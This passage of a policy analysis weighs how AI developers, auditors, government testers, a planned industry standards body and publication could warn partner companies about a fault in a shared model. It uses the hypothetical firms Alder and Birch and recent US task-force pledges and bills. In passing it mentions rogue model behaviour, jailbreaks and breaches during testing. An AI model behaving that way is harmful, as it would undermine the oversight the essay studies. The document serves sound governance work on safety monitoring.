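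The federal government is relying on voluntary cooperation. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, which Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called a rare effort to exert more power over them. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Such a system might cover the fault in Alder's model, which the state laws do not. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, and it has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. Rivals will benefit only if the system also sends warnings to them.

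### Testers and auditors with several clients

An auditor or government institute that tests models from several labs can recognize a shared fault without the labs talking to each other. The testing company Irregular did this in July 2026, when it warned four developers about breaches during its tests.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force gave leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the date. They also agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same day, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors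 to finish their work.

The pledge may not cover both companies in a broken partnership. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models much as Birch serves Alder's, but in this closest real parallel, only OpenAI has made the pledge. Microsoft has not, although it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceX has made the pledge, even though Elon Musk's AI company is outside the Forum.

Government testing has a similar gap. An executive order of June 2026 lets national security agencies examine the models most capable of hacking before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Developers can decline, and the agencies cannot approve or block a launch. Any review before release would also have ended long before Alder found its fault.

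If Alder told its auditor about the fault on Thursday, the auditor could warn Birch the same day, provided its contract with Alder allowed this. Getting that permission is the main difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, and they may want at least as much control over what evaluators tell a competitor. A contract could let the developer control publication but still allow the auditor to privately warn any company that serves an affected model. When the same fault appears in models from several labs, the auditor could warn them all without saying where it first saw the fault.

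Auditors have other weaknesses. The developer pays them and can replace them. If most labs hired the same firm, its blind spots would affect the whole industry. Testing also creates risks, as the breaches at Irregular showed.

Three proposals in Congress would give testers more independence. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues explain that SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two would rely on independent verification organizations. Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for fees, and those who worked at several labs could notice a fault that the labs shared. They would still need permission to tell one lab what they had seen at another. A regulator that could stop a company from offering a model would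 at least have a reason to find out who else offered it.

None of these bills is law, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so it could not help Birch in March 2027 even if Congress passed it now.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own AI standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three companies were working on it, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They had begun discussing it before Dario Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early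 in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

According to Stan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (a tentative name) would have standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Unlike the state laws, the reporting standard could cover near misses, require notice within a day, and oblige the Authority to alert every company that serves the affected model. The certification standard could require auditors to keep the right to pass on urgent warnings.

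Whether the Authority will do any of this is unknown, because the companies have not publicly settled its powers. It lacks the legal backing of FINRA, the stockbrokers' body. US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, which is overseen by a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a broker that quarrels with its competitors cannot simply leave and carry on. An AI developer presumably could leave the Authority, most likely after a falling-out with another member. The founders would need to decide whether a company that leaves must still report faults it found as a member, and whether the others must still warn it.

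The founders wanted federal oversight at first, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

Critics could argue that such a body would entrench its founders. Three of the strongest companies would help decide how everyone tests models and which auditors count as qualified. They could choose standards that their own systems already meet and that a startup could not afford. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission raised a similar objection to the labs' calls for regulation. Bill Gates makes a different criticism, that self-regulation is not enough for AI. They could both be right, since a standard can be too expensive for newcomers to meet and still too weak to constrain the companies that wrote it.

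The founders could fairly reply that companies acting only in their own interest would be unlikely to ask for federal oversight. But a body with government backing can shut out competitors even more effectively than a private one, so a better reply would be to change the Authority's design. It could reserve its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California and New York do, and seat smaller developers and outside experts on the committees that write its standards.

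The charge is much weaker against incident warnings than against tests and certificates, because a startup loses nothing by receiving a free warning about a dangerous fault. The Authority could therefore start by sending warnings to any company that needs them, including non-members, and leave certification until its critics have had a say in the rules.

### Publication

When a company publishes a fault, every rival can read about it, whatever the state of their relations. Anthropic found its own incidents in July 2026 because it had read OpenAI's public account. Neither company needed a contract or a common forum for this.

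But publication also reaches attackers. Alder would probably publish after repairing its own copy on Saturday, so Birch would learn of the fault at the same time as anyone who might exploit it, with its own copy still unrepaired. Alder could wait until Birch had moved all its customers, but that might take six months, and Birch could not protect them in the meantime unless someone had told it about the fault privately.

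Developers can reduce this danger by warning the affected companies first and setting a date for publication, as Google did with the chipmakers in 2017. The date prevents the warning from staying private indefinitely. If a private warning goes unanswered, developers can also publish a short notice that a serious fault exists, without the details needed to exploit it.

California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one, so this information does not depend on a developer's goodwill. The summaries must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they removed. Former partners can read the summaries, but a small repair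 to Alder's model might not count as a substantial change, so the March 4 fault could go unmentioned.

Publication therefore works better for evaluation methods and lessons from past incidents than for faults that still need fixing.

### How the arrangements fit together

The table applies the four tests to the fault that Alder found.

| Arrangement | Does it work without goodwill? | How fast is it? | Does the warning reach Birch? | What can go wrong? |
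|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing obligation | Mostly, if the companies signed it in time | 24 hours | Yes, directly | Alder hides the fault |
| Reporting laws | Yes, but usually only after serious harm | 24 hours to 15 days, to officials | Only if officials pass it on | Near misses go unreported |
| Auditors and government testers | Partly, since the developer usually controls access | Possibly the same day, but no deadline | Only if the tester may tell others | Confidentiality terms; dependence on the developer's fees |
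| Standards Authority | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on rules it has yet to write | Weak enforcement; standards that favor the founders |
| Publication | Only where the law requires it | Saturday at the earliest | Yes, along with everyone else | Attackers read it first |

The contract and publication complement each other best. Under the contract, Alder warns Birch while the fault is still secret, and later publication reaches companies that had no contract with Alder. A fixed publication date also gives Birch a reason to make its repairs promptly.

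Auditors would make the contract harder to evade. An auditor can inspect Alder's incident log, which Birch cannot, and Alder has less reason to withhold an incident when it is more likely to be caught. Auditors would help more if the Standards Authority certified only those who were free to pass on urgent warnings.

Lawmakers could also step in where companies are reluctant to negotiate. EU guidance already calls for drug companies to have a safety agreement in certain partnerships. A law could similarly require every frontier model license to include a continuing duty to warn, so neither side would have to bring up a future break. It could also require the authority that receives incident reports to alert every company that serves the model involved. These alerts would still help if a company ignored its contract but obeyed the law.

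Labs with separate models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, need a different combination of arrangements because they have no license between them and a fault in one lab's model may not exist in the other's. A shared auditor is the most promising option because it can test both models for the same fault. The labs can also share warnings about jailbreaks and attackers through the Frontier Model Forum, and publish the lessons once the danger has passed.
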